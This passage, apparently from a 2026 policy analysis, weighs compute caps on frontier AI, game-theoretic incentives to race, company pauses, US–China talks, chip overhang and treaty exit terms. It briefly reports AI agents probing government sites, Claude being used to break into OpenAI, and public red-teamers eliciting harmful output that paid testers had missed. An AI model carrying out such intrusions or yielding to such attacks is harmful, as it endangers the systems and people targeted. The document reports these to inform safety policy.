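This reply is convincing about how long a low cap can last if nothing slows the search for better methods, but less convincing about publishing. The draft already puts every sizeable cluster in a monitored facility, so inspectors could forbid experiments on better training methods there and leave people free to write and teach. Theory and small experiments would still improve methods, but perhaps slowly enough for a cap that has to last only a few years. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and a limit on experiments would probably not be enough for that.

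A full ban would also be harder to check now than when MIRI proposed it. The draft's checks rely on how few people can do the research, about 5,000 at the top companies. Governments would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the most sensitive organisations. But a permitted model can now do part of the research, on chips that inspectors have approved for inference. Interviews would not reveal that work unless someone knew about it, so inspectors would also need to see what the models were doing.

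## Whether rivals would keep to a limit, and what happens when it ends

Inspectors can make a limit harder to break in secret, but the countries and companies involved still have to want to keep it. A company that holds back while its rival races may lose customers, and a country may lose security. If either expects its rival to cheat, it has a reason to cheat first. Lifting the limit brings another danger, because developers could suddenly use the overhang of chips and methods that built up in the meantime.

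### When holding back pays

In a simple model, two equally strong governments must each choose between racing to build more capable AI and holding back. Winning the race is worth 10 points, losing it is worth 0, and if both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and gets 5 points on average. Racing is the better choice whatever the other government does, because it yields 10 points rather than 6 if the other holds back, and an average of 5 rather than 0 if the other races. Both governments therefore race and average 5 points, although both could have had 6. Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma.

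A risk of catastrophe can change the choice. Suppose that any race, even by one side alone, has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that costs both governments 10 points. A government that races alone then expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. The same method gives the other results:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 6, B 6 | A −4, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

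Each government now does best if both hold back, so it has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts. But holding back alone is the worst result, since that government loses the race and faces the catastrophe anyway. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

6p − 4(1 − p) > 2p − (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 43%.

How much the two governments need to trust each other depends on how dangerous they think the race is. If they put the risk at 30%, each has to be 64% sure that the other will hold back. At 20% or less, no amount of trust is enough, because racing alone is worth at least as much as joint restraint. Both governments also have to think the risk is high enough. If A puts it at 40% and B at 10%, B will race, and A will race too if it expects this. The example somewhat understates the value of holding back alone, because it assumes one racer is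 as dangerous as two. If competition makes developers careless, a government that drops out lowers the risk for everyone.

Fear of losing makes cooperation harder. Lawfare argues that a race for AI supremacy is misguided, but accepts that the country in second place could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. If losing carries a 10-point penalty instead of none, the trust each side needs to cooperate rises from 43% to 60%.

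Verification helps even governments that are less worried about catastrophe. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 8 points and joint restraint is worth 6, so each side would cheat if nobody could notice. If inspectors catch the cheating early and the other side starts racing again, the cheater gets only 3.5 points. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of detection is below about 44%. Inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to find enough of them before the cheater has a decisive lead.

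Past treaties suggest that rivals are more likely to keep to a limit when compliance is checked, though there are few examples. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight earlier agreements. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had detailed checks, and the United States and Russia followed it with further agreements.

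A lead in chips makes a deal less attractive to the leader but makes it easier for the leader to hold back alone. Suppose A has so many more chips than B that it would win a race 90% of the time. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a race is worth 7.1 points to A, so A would rather race than accept 6 points from a deal. A race is worth slightly less than zero to B, so B would welcome the deal. A would prefer the deal only if it thought the risk was above about 16%. But A can also hold back alone for a while, because it can start again before B catches up.

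### Companies that held back alone

Some companies held back in 2026 without any deal. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold after other work resumed, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "critical" danger level. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later.

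The September pause was the second in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI later wrote, as Constantin reports, that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", and it argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

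That cost is plausible. In the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and Yicai reports that OpenAI's growth had disappointed some of its investors. Safeguards also use computing power, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference takes about 20% as much compute as the inference itself.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause cost OpenAI, however. In September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Some of the chips it took off training may therefore have served paying customers. It is also hard to tell a safety pause from a training run that has gone badly, as sceptics pointed out online in August. A rival that can't tell the difference has little reason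 to pause too.

Companies have found it harder to act together. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a deal to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has proposed a wider version of this testing, in which the main American and Chinese developers would examine each other's systems before release (*AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown*, International Business Times, 2026). Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

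The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, does not limit AI capability. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises are voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that they create no binding rules, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

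A company can keep all of these promises and still race its rivals. The audits could become useful later if auditors told a regulator or the other signatories what they found. For now, companies pause for weeks at a time, as Anthropic also did when it postponed its next pretraining run. A leading company is unlikely to lose its position during such a short pause, so these pauses are poor evidence that it would accept a longer one if its rivals did not.

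### What the United States and China have agreed

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. Trump did not seem to share that fear. That month, after the leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown, he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

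The two governments talked about AI anyway. International Business Times' *U.S. And China Keep Racing To AI Dominance* (2026) describes plans for the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to meet China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for negotiations on AI, trade and rare earth minerals. Axios reported that after the two presidents met, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

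Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump now said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

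None of this restricts how capable either country's AI may become, but it may build some of the trust that a limit would need. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped later arms control agreements. Similar work on counting compute could start before either country agrees to a cap.

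China probably has the administrative means to enforce a limit at home, since it already requires developers to register and test their models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that China's rules, the most extensive in the world, did not dramatically slow innovation. That is encouraging for safety tests, but it is little evidence of whether China would accept a rule designed to slow AI down.

Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. In early December he called the chances of that "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). His position makes sense if the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival does not. That reasoning applies better to a full pause than to a short slowdown, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down briefly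 on its own without losing it.

Britain is planning an agreement on AI among the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, is not a member, so any limit on chips would need a separate arrangement with it.

### How far behind the followers are

China has much less computing power than the United States. It has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two data centres gives only a rough idea of the gap between the countries. Based on the relationship Ho and colleagues measured between training compute and progress, 14 times as much compute is equivalent to about ten months of progress.

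The gap between published models may be smaller. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that in December the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI put the gap for hacking skills at six to seven months in October, and Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months overall. If time horizons double every four months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about 30%. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead is probably longer than these figures.

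### Would a domestic slowdown hand China the lead?

The race objection is that American limits would slow only American developers. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait Amodei proposed would delay superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, they would get there a month before the Americans if they were three months behind now, and three months after them if they were seven months behind. The 15% cap on capabilities compute might delay the Americans by a year, which is longer than either lead.

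Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American methods to steal. A post on AI leadership in 2028 by Anthropic, which supports strict export controls, is consistent with this. It attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. Theft is also a real possibility. In September, Hashim and colleagues reported that security researchers had used Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets.

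How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and American developers halve their speed. If the Chinese developers copy nothing, they catch up after 14 months. If half of their progress comes from copying, that half slows down too, so they continue at three-quarters of their old speed and need 28 months. With a three-month gap, they need six months if they copy nothing and 12 if half of their progress comes from copying. Developers who only copied would never catch up, since copying can't take anyone past the leader.

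So the reply works for a slowdown of several months, and perhaps of a year or two, but not for a halt of decades, because a follower who depended on copying would have time to learn to do without it. *America First* discusses whether the United States could pace AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That advantage would also shrink during a long halt.

How much the objection matters also depends on the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This is convincing for tests and audits, which use little of a company's compute, but not for the 15% cap. Chip exports could matter more than either, because the more advanced chips China can buy, the less time the United States can hold back without falling behind.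 Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### What builds up under a limit

A cap on training runs does not stop companies from buying chips, which they still need to serve customers. If a cap held training runs at 10^26 FLOP for three years while the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, capacity would be about 18 times as large when the cap ended. A developer who then used 18 times as much compute for a single run as the cap had allowed would gain about 0.48 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a rise that took the frontier over ten months in their data.

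A complete halt to training could leave a larger overhang, because developers could not use new methods as researchers found them. If methods improved at the usual rate for three years, the first large run afterwards would combine the new methods with the new chips. It would gain about 1.4 units, or two and a half years of progress, in perhaps a few months. The model would be no more capable than it would have been without the halt, but people would have had no chance to study the intermediate models or to prepare schools, hospitals and power grids for them.

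The overhang also makes cheating more tempting. A government that broke a new cap would gain very little, but one that broke it after three years could jump ahead in one training run. An agreement that both sides were happy to keep in the first year might therefore need better inspections by the third year.

One reply is to limit the stock of chips as well as the size of training runs. If the number of chips stayed constant, developers would gain only from better methods when the cap ended. But this would leave customers with less computing power for everything else and directly hurt chipmakers. Parekh points out that Nvidia's investors have much less to fear from the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers than from a cap on compute.

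Another reply is to raise the limit in steps. Three increases of 2.6 times each would use up the same 18-fold stock of computing capacity, and each would add only about three and a half months of progress. Inspectors could test the new models after each increase and stop further increases if they found a problem. This works well if the agreement ends as planned, but it doesn't help if a government leaves early and uses all its chips at once.

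### Deciding when to loosen a limit

Governments have little experience of ending an agreement because it has succeeded. None of the eight treaties Finke examined defines when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a country can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for instance, and North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many countries do not accept that withdrawal as valid.

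In a paper presented in July 2026, Finke asks under what conditions a cap on training compute should be allowed to rise. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Finke judges each condition by four aims, in order of importance: it should reflect the real level of risk, preserve each country's freedom to decide for itself, be easy to check, and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition meets all four.

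A limit could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check but has no connection to the risk. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up, which would add to the overhang. The limit could instead end after a period without AI accidents. That is a little more informative about the risk, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations reflects the risk best, though countries could disagree about how much progress was enough.

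Even a precise safety test can mislead. In one experiment that Finke describes, developers paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Countries that had relied on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

Finke therefore recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member countries would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

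The plan has the advantage of putting the limit in place before anyone knows exactly when to lift it. But a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that a smaller group of countries could approve the conditions, although the United States and China would probably both insist on belonging to it.

The notice period has a similar gap. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that, so members could respond if an outsider began to build one. But a member that already had the chips would not have to build anything. With about 42,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP about ten weeks after its notice expired. Limiting the stock of chips would therefore make the withdrawal clause much safer.

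Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter cap with no end date. They suggest that governments might wait to lift it until alignment researchers have had years of success at solving problems, there is a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Governments might also need to create a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Meanwhile, members would put pressure on countries outside the agreement, starting with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. The conditions for lifting the cap are more demanding than an end date, but a country that lost patience could still leave.

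### AI 2040: Plan A

In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree on a limit in 2029, which delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

The plan centres on what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint AI regulatory regime. Companies publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of competitors around the world catch up. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that cheats could lose its own data centres.

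In terms of the table, the plan reduces the reward for racing alone and makes cheating easier to see. Publishing all research also keeps any company from building up secret methods to use when the limit loosens. But it gives those methods to anyone with undeclared chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

Under the plan, AI development continues in steps until AI outperforms top human experts in the mid-2030s, then pauses at that level. According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries use tradable limits on compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. They report that the plan's creators give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. One of the creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

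In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan depends on an American president who can quickly compel companies, reorganise data centres and commit the country for a decade. But private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims and the Senate has to consent to treaties. Friedman adds that frightening a government does not give it the skills and agencies a task requires.

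In August, four of the plan's creators partly addressed this objection. The scenario puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad as soon as possible. American auditors would then have some practice measuring compute inside companies before they had to do it in China. However, the United States would have to limit itself first, and a lead of three to seven months gives it little time to get China to join.
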